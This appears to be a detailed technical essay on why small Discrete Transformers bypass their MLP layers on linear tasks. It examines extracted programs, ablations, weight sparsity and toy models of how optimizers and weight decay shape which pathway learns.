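The running sum, in which the output at each position is the total of all the numbers so far, gives an even shorter program. For tasks that depend on the entire past, Zhang and colleagues have the network predict the outputs one after another, and the sequence it reads includes its earlier outputs. The latest total is therefore already in the sequence, and the network only has to add one new number to it, which makes the task nearly the same as adding two numbers.

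The offset in the program fits a sequence that lists the inputs first and the totals after them. Take three inputs, 3, 5 and 2, followed by their running totals, 3, 8 and 10:

3, 5, 2, 3, 8, 10.

For the inputs 3, 5, 2, the running totals are 3, 8, 10. The network can produce each new total by adding the number two places back to the current total, so 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 + 2 = 10. With ten inputs, the number needed is nine places back, and the extracted program has a head with that offset. The program's output is 1.00·V0 + 1.00·V1, with no other terms, even though the network had two heads and two MLPs.

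The spring task follows the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, a weighted sum of three numbers, where y is the simulated output and x is the input. In the extracted program, one head fetches the output before last, another fetches the new input, and the read-out combines them with the latest output, using weights of 1.00 and −1.00 that match the rule. The program also includes an MLP term with a weight of 0.04. The formula for this MLP is long, but its variables cancel when multiplied out, leaving a constant close to zero. The network therefore in effect bypasses its MLPs on this task too.

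### Tasks that need the MLP

The networks did use their MLPs when a task required a nonlinear step. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of the same size, with one layer, two heads and two MLPs, on the parity of the last two bits and on the larger of the last two numbers. The simplified programs are

parity: a + b − 2ab

larger number: b + ReLU(a − b).

These results rule out one explanation for the bypass, that the MLPs in this architecture are too small or too hard to train to be useful.

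The programs before simplification are less tidy. For parity, one MLP computes

V3 = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61,

and the output is −0.56·V3 + 0.17·V0 + 0.07·V1 + 0.10·V2, where V1 and V2 both hold the previous bit. Multiplying out the MLP's contribution gives about

−2.00ab + 0.82a + 0.82b + 0.01.

The read-out adds the remaining 0.17a and 0.17b directly, which brings both weights to 0.99, or 1 up to rounding. Parity needs the MLP only for the product ab. The network sends more than 80% of the addition of a and b through the MLP, although it could do all of it in the read-out, as it does for the sum.

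The network for the larger number combines two formulas that are equally short. The maximum equals b + ReLU(a − b), and it also equals a + ReLU(b − a). The extracted program multiplies out to approximately

0.88[b + ReLU(a − b)] + 0.12[a + ReLU(b − a)].

Each bracket equals the correct answer, so any two weights that add up to 1 would work. Simplifying the formula merges the two parts, which hides this mixture.

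For the smaller of two numbers, the read-out gives the current number a direct weight of 0.29 and the previous number 0.42. If both numbers are 10, the correct answer is 10, but the direct terms supply only 7.1. The MLP has to supply the other 2.9, even though equal numbers need no comparison. A network that kept linear work out of the MLP would have direct weights that add up to 1, as they do for the maximum.

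When an MLP is active, training can leave part of the linear work in the MLP, so its absence from the sum does not reflect a general tendency to do linear work in the read-out. This comparison is based on one printed program per task, and other runs might divide the work differently.

Symbolic regression finds formulas that match an MLP's outputs but may not describe how it works inside. The program for the logical AND of two bits divides one bit by the other, after shifting both, even though AND is simply the product ab. This formula is correct on all four possible inputs, as many others would be, but an MLP built from ReLU units cannot perform division, so it must compute its outputs another way. The same is true of the product in the parity program, if the MLP uses ReLU. The absence of an MLP from a program is easier to interpret, because it comes from the read-out weights and doesn't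 depend on which formula PySR found.

### Accuracy and failures

Zhang and colleagues report results for 29 tasks. For the 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, they round the program's output and count how often it is correct. Twenty programs have an accuracy of 1.00, including those for the sum, the difference, the larger number and the equality test. For the other five tasks, which have continuous outputs, they report only the size of the error.

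Four programs fall short:

| Task | Accuracy of the program | Error of the program | Error of the network in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

Both error columns give root mean squared errors. The last column is the square root of the training loss, which Zhang and colleagues average over three seeds. In each row, the program is about as inaccurate as the network, so the program's errors seem to come from the network's failure to learn the task rather than from the extraction.

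Limited depth may explain some of these failures. Each head copies a single number and each MLP combines only a few, so a network needs several layers to gather information from many positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Long division could be one of them, because it carries a remainder from digit to digit. Michaud and colleagues' earlier method for recurrent networks also did not solve division by 3 or the magnetic task perfectly.

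The high success rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks from the original benchmark, such as recognising whether a string of bits is a palindrome, if they could not express the rules with general symbolic operators. Most of the remaining tasks therefore have a short formula, so a short program for one of them is less surprising than it would be for other tasks.

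### From "strong" to "frequently"

The January 2026 preprint presents the bypass as a sign of a "strong inductive bias towards parsimony". The ICML version says only that on simple instances the model "frequently" learns to bypass the MLP and do the arithmetic in the read-out. The later wording fits the evidence better, but it doesn't specify how often the bypass occurs.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their runs ended in a bypass. The printed programs show that it can happen, but three seeds per task would be too few to estimate precisely how often. Even if only 37% of all runs ended in a bypass, there would be about a 5% chance that three out of three did (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation performance could also favour one mechanism, if networks that add in the read-out reach a slightly lower error than those that add through an MLP.

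The evidence for the difference of two numbers is less direct than for the sum. The task has an accuracy of 1.00, but the paper does not print its program. What it does report is the length of the program before and after pruning:

| Task | Lines before pruning | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | 34 | 28 |
| Difference of the last two numbers | 33 | 22 |

These counts suggest which parts remain. They roughly fit programs with 16 lines of fixed code, 6 lines per head and 3 per MLP. A program with two heads and two MLPs would then have 34 lines, and removing both MLPs would leave 28, which matches the sum. For the difference, 22 lines would correspond to one head and no MLP, although its program starts at 33 lines instead of the predicted 34. If this reading is right, the pruned program for the difference is the shortest mechanism that solves the task, with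 one head fetching the previous number and the read-out subtracting it.

The MLPs were still in both programs until pruning removed them. Pruning cuts the program for the difference by a third, so its final length depends partly on the extraction method. A researcher who measured simplicity by program length would get different answers at different pruning thresholds. The length before pruning is not a good measure either, because a part takes up the same number of lines whether its weight is 1 or 0.001.

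Pruning probably did not create the bypass, however. If the MLPs had made a real contribution, deleting them would have made the program less accurate than the network. The reported errors show no such loss:

| Task | Error of the network in training | Error of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | 0.000094 | 0.000082 |
| Difference of the last two numbers | 0.000000026 | 0.000000027 |
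| Running sum | 0.00000013 | 0.00000013 |

The comparison is rough, because the network's error is an average over three seeds on training data, while the program's error comes from test data. But on the difference task, even a deleted term that changed the output by one thousandth would have raised the error more than ten thousandfold. The deleted terms must therefore have been very small, so these networks were already close to skipping the nonlinear block before anyone shortened their programs.

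The network's design is a more serious problem for the claim of a bias. Zhang and colleagues built the Discrete Transformer to yield concise programs. Its separate numbers, copying heads, small MLPs and falling temperature all remove mechanisms that an ordinary transformer could use. The read-out has direct access to every number in the list throughout training and can give each one any weight, while an MLP must first learn which entries to read and receives a mixture of them early in training. The network could therefore bypass the MLP as much because of its architecture as because of gradient descent.

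The default networks' programs for gravity and free-body motion, which are also linear tasks, send part of the calculation through MLPs. Zhang and colleagues use two-layer networks for these tasks, so the difference could come from the tasks, the extra layer or chance. Varying the number of parts while keeping the task fixed is a better way to separate these explanations.

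## What happens when parts are removed or added

Zhang and colleagues removed the Discrete Transformer's MLPs, hid part of the sequence from it, and trained networks of up to four layers on the same tasks. Removing parts sometimes led to a shorter program, and adding parts sometimes led to a longer one. Neither would happen if training always settled on the simplest mechanism available. Still, several networks kept to the shortest program despite having many spare parts.

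### Taking away the MLPs

A network needs no MLP to add the last two numbers, only one attention head to fetch the previous number. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one head and no MLP from three random seeds, and it learned the task every time. Its program has 22 lines and a reported error of zero. The spring task needs two heads because its rule combines the latest output with two numbers from elsewhere in the sequence. A network with two heads and no MLP also learned this task every time, with a 28-line program.

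The default network typically uses an MLP to find the larger of two numbers, a and b, by computing b + ReLU(a − b). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to make the comparison instead. It attended to whichever of the last two positions held the larger number and copied that number.

For example, let the score of a position be the number there, minus 100 if the position is more than one step back. For the sequence 3, 5, 5, 2, the scores at the last position are −97, −95, 5 and 2. The third position has the highest score, so the head copies its number, 5, which is the larger of the last two numbers.

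Without MLPs, the program for finding the smaller of two numbers outputs 1.00·V1, where V1 is the number the first head copies. The second head has a disordered attention pattern, and the program doesn't use its output. In the program for finding the larger number, the second head duplicates the first, and the output is 1.07·V1 − 0.07·V2. V1 and V2 both hold the correct answer and their weights add up to 1, so the duplicate doesn't change the result.

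The default mechanism was therefore not the simplest available, at least by number of parts. It used a head and an MLP where a head alone is enough, and the default network had the same kind of heads. The printed program for the smaller number has 14 lines without the MLP and about 17 with it. The program for the larger number has 19 lines without the MLP, but five describe the duplicate head.

However, line counts make the head look simpler than it is. One line of Python can find the larger of the last two numbers, but the network needs a learned encoding to turn numbers into suitable attention scores. A head that always copies the previous number only needs a higher attention score at the right offset. A measure that counted the weights inside each part might rank the two mechanisms differently.

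Removing the MLPs did not always lead to another solution. On the parity of the last two bits, networks with one or two heads and no MLP failed from all three seeds. Their root mean squared error was 0.485, barely better than the 0.5 that a network would get by always answering 1/2. Yet two heads are enough for an exact solution, because for bits

parity(a, b) = max(a, b) − min(a, b).

Subtracting the smaller bit from the larger gives 1 − 1 = 0 if both bits are 1, and 1 − 0 = 1 if only one is. One head can copy the larger bit and the other the smaller, as in the programs above, and the read-out can subtract them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training reliably succeeds once a network has the minimum parts for a task, but this case seems to be an exception. The mechanism was available only in the sense that some setting of the weights implements it, and gradient descent could not find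 that setting.

### Hiding recent outputs

The rule for the spring task is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, where y is the output and x the input. Zhang and colleagues masked yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂, so that the network could not use them. A different rule still works. The original rule also holds one step earlier, so yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁. Substituting this for yₜ₋₁ cancels yₜ₋₂ and leaves

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁.

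The network learned this rule. If the spring starts at rest and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 1, 1, 0, −1. The original rule calculates the fourth output as 0 − 1 + 0, and the new rule calculates it as −1 + 0 + 0.

Both formulas have three terms with weights of 1 or −1, but the original rule needs only two heads and the new rule needs three. The original needs one fewer because the latest output, yₜ₋₁, is already in the residual stream at the current position. In this task, the network used the two-head mechanism by default and switched to the three-head one only when the two-head mechanism could not work.

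The two rules agree on sequences that follow the law of the spring, including the training data. They are still different functions, because changing a single past output would make their predictions differ.

The program for the masked task also includes MLPs that output constants and a head that copies one of these constants. They make the program longer, but their combined effect on the output is only about 0.0002.

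### Adding heads and MLPs

Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the network on three tasks. The table gives the length, in lines, of the programs extracted from some of the one-layer networks. A dash means that all three runs failed.

| Heads | MLPs | Sum of last two | Spring | Parity of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 22 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | – | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 22 | 28 | – |
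| 2 | 1 | 22 | 28 | 31 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 28 | 34 |
| 2 | 4 | 34 | 28 | 39 |
| 2 | 8 | 22 | 28 | 52 |
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 4 | 36 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 31 | 42 | 54 |
| 8 | 8 | 41 | 71 | 78 |

The spring column contains the paper's best evidence of a preference for short mechanisms. Six networks with one to eight MLPs have programs of exactly 28 lines, the same length as the program for the network with no MLPs. Each program has roughly 16 lines of fixed code, plus 6 per head and 3 per MLP, so 28 lines are enough for two heads and no MLP. They would also fit one head and two MLPs, but every network with one head failed. Two of the six networks had four heads, enough parts for the longer spring rule or a mixture of the two rules, but they used the shorter rule.

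The sum is an easier task, but its program lengths are less consistent. The program from the network with two heads and eight MLPs has the minimum of 22 lines, while the one from the network with two heads and four MLPs has 34. Counting lines the same way, the 34-line program must include at least two MLPs. With one head and one MLP, the program for the sum is as long as the program for parity, which needs its MLP. These lengths do not prove that an MLP did any of the addition, because an MLP that remains after pruning may output only a constant, as in the masked spring task. The paper lists one length per architecture, and chance differences between runs could explain some of the variation.

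### Adding layers

Extra layers lengthen the programs more consistently.

| Layers | Heads per layer | MLPs per layer | Sum of last two | Spring | Parity of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 28 | 34 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 53 | 52 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 41 | 71 | 78 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 86 | 68 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 74 | 101 | 76 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 123 | 115 | 102 |

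Zhang and colleagues trained 27 different architectures with two or more layers on the sum. The shortest program from any of them has 47 lines, more than twice the minimum of 22. The 22-line mechanism was available in all 27, since the read-out can use the input and one first-layer head and give everything else a weight of zero. By program length, the deeper networks did not learn the simplest mechanism available to them.

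The networks also did not use all their components. The largest has 32 heads and 32 MLPs, and a program that included them all would have about 300 lines by the line costs above, but the actual program has 123. Pruning accounts for some of the difference, but the table does not separate its effect from that of training.

The added length had little effect on accuracy. The error on the sum rose to 0.13 and 0.18 in two of the four-layer architectures, but Zhang and colleagues still count all of their runs as successes. They attribute the longer programs to redundancy. For example, several heads learned to fetch the same previous number.

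A large network can yield a short program even if it has many parts it doesn't need. The method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* prunes parts that have no causal effect before producing the program, so the program describes the parts that affect the output. Those may be a small share of what the network learned.

### Gravity and free-body motion

In the default networks for gravity and free-body motion, the extra parts contribute to the computation. Each network has two layers, with two heads and three MLPs per layer. The algebra below is calculated from the published code, and Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

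A body moves at a constant speed unless a force acts on it. If yₜ is its position and the input xₜ is the change in its velocity, then

(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) = xₜ,

which gives the rule yₜ = 2yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. Two heads and the read-out are enough to compute it, as in the spring task. The free-body program does something else:

| Entry | Source | Content | Weight in the read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
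| V0 | Current position in the sequence | yₜ₋₁ | 1.19 |
| V1 | Head | xₜ | 1.00 |
| V2 | Head | xₜ₋₁ | 0.50 |
| V4 | MLP | −0.26yₜ₋₁ + 0.04 | −0.65 |
| V5 | MLP | −0.21yₜ₋₁ − 0.04 | −0.65 |
| V6 | Head that copies V4 from two places back | −0.26yₜ₋₃ + 0.04 | 1.06 |
| V7 | Head that copies V5 from two places back | −0.21yₜ₋₃ − 0.04 | 1.06 |

The latest output, yₜ₋₁, reaches the read-out directly and through both MLPs. Its total weight is

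1.19 + 0.65 × (0.26 + 0.21) ≈ 1.50.

The older output, yₜ₋₃, arrives only through the MLPs and the heads that copy their results. Its total weight is

−1.06 × (0.26 + 0.21) ≈ −0.50.

The constants cancel, and the whole program reduces to

yₜ ≈ 1.5yₜ₋₁ − 0.5yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + 0.5xₜ₋₁.

The formula above is a longer equivalent of the usual rule. One step earlier, the usual rule gives yₜ₋₁ = 2yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁, so yₜ₋₂ = (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₃ − xₜ₋₁)/2. Substituting this for yₜ₋₂ in the rule for yₜ produces the formula.

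The gravity program has different weights but reduces to the same formula with a constant of about −1.5. A steady downward pull of 1 per step explains the constant, because the pull adds −1 to the usual rule directly and another −1/2 through the substitution for yₜ₋₂.

Each active MLP in these two programs is linear over the data, since it only multiplies a number by a constant and adds another constant. The read-out could do the same scaling itself, but the network still depends on the MLPs. Suppose a body with no force acting on it has been at positions 100, 102 and 104. The full free-body formula correctly gives 1.5 × 104 − 0.5 × 100 = 106. With the MLPs' contributions set to zero, including the copies that the later heads make, the output would be 1.19 × 104, or about 124.

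These networks thus do linear arithmetic in their nonlinear blocks, although they could have bypassed them. In the free-body task, they use four heads and two MLPs when two heads would be enough. The program is longer than necessary even for the rule it implements, since three heads could fetch xₜ, xₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₃ directly.

However, the longer rule is simpler when measured by the size of its coefficients. The squared ℓ2 norm is 2² + 1² + 1² = 6 for the usual rule and 1.5² + 0.5² + 1² + 0.5² = 3.75 for the longer rule. The ℓ1 norms are 4 and 3.5. Mixtures of the two rules also fit the data, but none has a squared norm below about 3.71. These figures leave out the weights inside the MLPs, so they are only a hint that a preference for small weights could have led to the longer rule.

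The spring task does not support the same explanation. An equal mixture of its two rules would have a squared norm of 2, compared with 3 for either rule alone. Three of the one-layer networks have four heads, exactly enough for this mixture. Two have 28-line programs, which are too short to contain anything but the usual rule. The third has a 42-line program, which is long enough to include all four heads, so it could contain either rule or a mixture.

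### Penalising the extra parts

Zhang and colleagues shortened the programs by adding a small penalty for large read-out weights during training. In a four-layer network with four heads and four MLPs per layer, an ℓ1 penalty of 0.001 on the read-out cut the program for the sum to 22 lines. Without the penalty, the program had 78 lines according to the paper's text, though the accompanying table gives 86.

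With the penalty, the program from this much larger network was as short as the one from a network with a single head and no MLP. The larger network could therefore learn the short mechanism, but it did not do so under ordinary training. If training had a strong built-in preference for simplicity, the network would be expected to learn that mechanism without the penalty.

Splitting one head's weight among identical copies doesn't change the ℓ1 norm, but the penalty discourages small weights on useless entries and duplicates that partly cancel. In the program for the larger number, the weights of 1.07 and −0.07 have an ℓ1 norm of 1.14, while a single head with a weight of 1 would do the same job with a norm of 1. The large drop in length may mean that much of the extra code came from these two kinds of terms.

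Slower annealing, in which the temperature falls more gradually, made large networks more accurate. On the spring task, Zhang and colleagues trained a network of the same size with annealing over 25, 50 and 100 passes through the data:

| Passes | Mean squared error in training |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00369 |
| 50 | 0.00000235 |
| 100 | 0.000000394 |

They suggest that competition between redundant parts needs time to resolve before the network's solution becomes fixed. The errors are consistent with this explanation, but they do not measure redundancy, because a network can become more accurate while keeping all its duplicate parts.

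### Imposing sparsity on every weight

The ℓ1 penalty acts only on the read-out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a much stricter limit to small language models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This limits the ℓ0 norm, the number of nonzero weights. Two identical heads count twice as much toward this limit as one, however small their weights are.

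Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of parts and connections that performs the task when every other part outputs only its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model did not contain a good substitute.

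The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

When Gao and colleagues widened their models but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits became smaller and the models predicted text better. The extra width added places for weights but did not increase their number, so the circuits did not gain parts. Adding heads or MLPs to the Discrete Transformer had the opposite effect. Each one brings its own weights, and without the ℓ1 penalty, only ordinary training discourages their use.

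For a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues also describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models. The comparison included Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters.

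Even the sparse models had redundant parts, and Gao and colleagues had to remove a few by hand to get the smallest circuit for a task about closing nested lists. That circuit has seven parts and four connections. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

This shortcut fails on long lists, where the extra text dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues predicted the failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method. If so, dense models may have larger circuits partly because they spread the same algorithm over more connections, and counting parts would overstate the algorithm's complexity.

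## Why training can favour the direct linear path

When a network starts learning to add two numbers, the current number is already in the residual stream, so a read-out weight can reduce the error from the first step. An MLP helps only once its own weights and the read-out weight on its output have grown. This difference in speed is one possible cause of the bypass. Other possible causes are the size of the starting weights, the optimizer (the rule that uses the slopes of the loss to update the weights), weight decay and the architecture.

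A model with three weights is enough to compare most of these causes by hand. Suppose the correct output equals the input x, and the network outputs (a + bc)x, where a is the weight of the direct path and b and c are the weights of the two layers in a path through an MLP without its ReLU. Any weights with a + bc = 1 solve the task exactly, and a is the direct path's share of the solution. The model only illustrates the causes, and its numbers are not predictions for a transformer.

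### A head start for the direct path

Let r = 1 − a − bc be the remaining error and r²/2 the loss. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = r, db/dt = rc, dc/dt = rb.

The direct weight grows at the rate r regardless of its size. The deeper path's weights, b and c, each grow at a rate that depends on the other's size, so both barely move when both are small. Trained alone, the direct path gets halfway to the target in 0.69 units of time. The deeper path alone takes 2.3 units if b and c start at 0.1, and 4.6 if they start at 0.01.

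Now let both paths learn together, from a = 0 and b = c = b₀. The weights b and c stay equal, and dividing db/dt by da/dt gives db/da = b, so b = b₀eᵃ. The deeper path therefore contributes b₀²e²ᵃ, and training ends when the error reaches zero:

a + b₀²e²ᵃ = 1.

The direct path ends with about 0.94 of the signal when b₀ = 0.1, but about 0.42 when b₀ = 0.5. With small starting weights, the direct path removes most of the error that drives the deeper path's growth before the deeper path has grown much. Larger starting weights let the deeper path grow before that happens.

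Research on linear networks with several parallel pathways describes the same competition. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that under gradient flow the shallower pathway learns faster and absorbs the signal. In an experiment in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), researchers used two pathways of equal depth and held one back for the first 200 passes through the data. That pathway learned only the feature that they had permanently removed from the other pathway.

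The deeper path can also start learning quickly even when its initial output is zero. If b = 0 and c = 1, for example, b grows as quickly as a, and the direct path ends with slightly less than half of the signal. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) likewise finds that the imbalance between a pathway's starting weights affects whether one pathway finishes learning before another begins. An MLP's near-zero initial output is therefore not enough to predict a bypass.

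Nonlinear networks can also learn a linear solution first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier can explain most of a network's early progress and that the network learns more complex functions later.

However, an early simple solution may not last. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to infer a linear rule from examples, with every rule drawn from a fixed set. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first approximated a general method that works for any linear rule, then moved to a more complex method that was specialised to the set and had a lower loss. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. On the sum, a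 bypass already has zero loss, so a more complex mechanism could not displace it by being more accurate.

### How the optimizer changes the race

Zhang and colleagues trained the Discrete Transformer with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's average recent slope by the typical size of its recent slopes. A weight with a small but steady slope therefore changes about as fast as one with a large slope, which removes much of the direct path's early advantage.

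A rough picture of Adam gives every weight steps of equal size. After each weight has grown by s, the direct path carries s and the deeper path carries (b₀ + s)², so training ends when

s + (b₀ + s)² = 1.

For b₀ = 0.1 the solution is s ≈ 0.56, compared with 0.94 under gradient flow.

| Starting size of b and c | Direct share, gradient flow | Direct share, equal-sized steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
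| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

When all weights move in equal steps, the deeper path carries more than a third of the signal even if the weights start tiny, and a wider MLP carries more. If ten hidden units each start at 0.1, the direct path carries about 0.64 of the signal under gradient flow and 0.19 with equal steps. Learning speed alone therefore poorly explains a near-total bypass in a network trained with AdamW.

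Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a similar difference in networks that do contain ReLU. They trained two-layer networks to separate one cluster of points on the left from two clusters on the right, one above the other. The most accurate boundary between the classes is bent. With the same architecture and data, gradient descent produced a straight boundary and Adam a bent one. They prove the difference for Adam without momentum (averaging over past steps), which takes exactly the equal-sized steps used above. The two boundaries are different functions, but the result shows that the optimizer can determine whether a network uses its nonlinearity.

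They also cite a result that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, while Adam approaches the one with the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the size of the largest weight). In the three-weight model, the exact solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm has a = b = c ≈ 0.62, so a preference for a small ℓ∞ norm favours using every path. The equal-step solution approaches the same weights as b₀ approaches zero.

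Step size can also matter. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, and gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* reports that large steps move part of the signal from shallow pathways to deeper ones, because a solution with the whole signal in one shallow pathway is sharper. This result does not carry over to a direct path with a single weight. In the three-weight model, the sharpness of an exact solution is 1 + b² + c². It is 1 for the bypass and 3 when the deeper path carries everything with b = c = 1, so large steps would favour the bypass.

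### Weight decay and the size of the target

Weight decay favours small weights rather than fast-growing ones. Its effect in the three-weight model depends on which exact solution has the smallest a² + b² + c². Let the target be k instead of 1, and let p = bc be the deeper path's contribution. For any positive p, b² + c² is smallest when b and c both equal √p, and then it is 2p. The direct path supplies the remaining k − p, so the total cost is

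(k − p)² + 2p.

A small increase in a raises the penalty by 2a per unit, while a small increase in p always raises it by 2 per unit. Increasing a therefore adds less to the penalty until a reaches 1, after which increasing p adds less. For k = 1, the minimum is at a = 1 and p = bc = 0, so the direct path bypasses the deeper one completely. For k above 1, a stays at 1 and the deeper path contributes k − 1.

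| Target k | Direct and deeper paths, gradient flow from b₀ = 0.1 | Direct and deeper paths, smallest squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 1.70 and 0.30 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 2.19 and 0.81 | 1 and 2 |

Both causes make the deeper path carry a larger share of the target when the target is larger, and the published programs loosely fit this pattern. The networks that bypass their MLPs learned rules with weights of 1 or −1. The gravity and free-body networks use their MLPs, and the usual rules for those tasks include a weight of 2. However, these networks also have a second layer, which could also explain why they use their MLPs.

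At a target of exactly 1, the preference for the direct path is weak. The penalty becomes 1 + p², where p is the share of the signal sent through the deeper path, so sending a tenth of the signal that way raises the penalty by only 1%. Under gradient flow with an ℓ2 penalty of strength λ, p shrinks at a rate of about 2λp² once the error has settled and while p is well above λ, so the shrinking slows as p approaches zero.

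### Preferences for low rank

The step above that replaces b² + c² with 2p has a counterpart for matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If the product of two weight matrices is fixed, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the nuclear norm of the product. A penalty on squared weights in two successive layers therefore acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the singular values of the product, and tends to make some of them exactly zero, which lowers the product's rank.

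In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu study this preference in a simplified transformer layer that weights all positions equally. They trained it on facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and added the trivial task of mapping each B to itself. The model could then answer questions asking for C given A, although it had never seen one. They prove that the solution with the smallest nuclear norm answers all these questions correctly on the simplest version of the task. Gradient descent need not reach that solution, but the trained weights closely match it. On harder versions, GPT-2-style models with smaller starting weights kept more of their accuracy, and weight decay also improved performance.

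*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) finds that deep ReLU networks favour low-rank weights as they move away from very small starting weights. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ to the power 1/4 times any other. The guaranteed gap is modest, a factor of two in layer 16.

A preference for low rank could limit how many independent directions each path uses, but it cannot by itself explain why a network adds in the read-out rather than in an MLP. The sum turns two numbers into one, so as a linear map it has rank 1 whether the read-out or an MLP computes it.

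### One head at 1.00 and its duplicate at 0.01

In the program for the sum, Zhang and colleagues report read-out weights of 1.00 and 0.01 for two heads that copy the same number. A preference for small read-out weights, in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm, would favour splitting the weight evenly between the heads. An ℓ2 explanation would therefore not predict this result unless it also included the weights that produce the attention patterns.

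The training schedule is another reason to doubt that weight decay had much effect. Zhang and colleagues do not report its strength, but λ = 0.01 is a common setting. If both heads copied the previous number throughout the second half of training, their read-out weights would receive identical gradients. AdamW would move them by nearly the same amount, and only weight decay would change the gap between them. Each step shrinks the gap by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Over the second half of the published schedule, this would cut the gap to about 1% of its size at the halfway point and leave the weights close to 0.5 each. So either the decay was much weaker than 0.01, the heads became duplicates late in training, or the selected checkpoint came from early in training.

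This also makes weight decay a less likely cause of the bypass. Under gradient flow, a difference between the weights of duplicate heads shrinks at the relative rate λ, while the deeper path in the three-weight model shrinks at the relative rate 2λp, which is slower whenever p is below one half. If the heads were duplicates for most of training, decay strong enough to eliminate a path through an MLP should have evened out their weights first.

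A race between the heads explains the uneven weights more easily. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses networks that start from very small weights. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few units, where a unit can be a hidden neuron or an attention head. Any solution at which a narrow network stops learning also exists in a wider one, usually as a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Training can move from one saddle point to the next, adding one or a few effective units each time, so the loss shows long plateaus separated by sudden drops.

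For linear attention, a simplified form without softmax, the cause is a rich-get-richer effect. The weights within a head multiply one another, so a head that starts slightly ahead also grows faster. The simplest equation with this property is dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

Suppose two heads start at 0.01 and 0.005. At t = 99 the first reaches 1, while the second is at 1/(200 − 99), or about 0.01. If one head is enough to bring the error to zero, growth stops and the second head remains small. The match with the published weights depends on the starting values. If the heads started at 0.1 and 0.05, the second would be at about 0.09 when the first reached 1.

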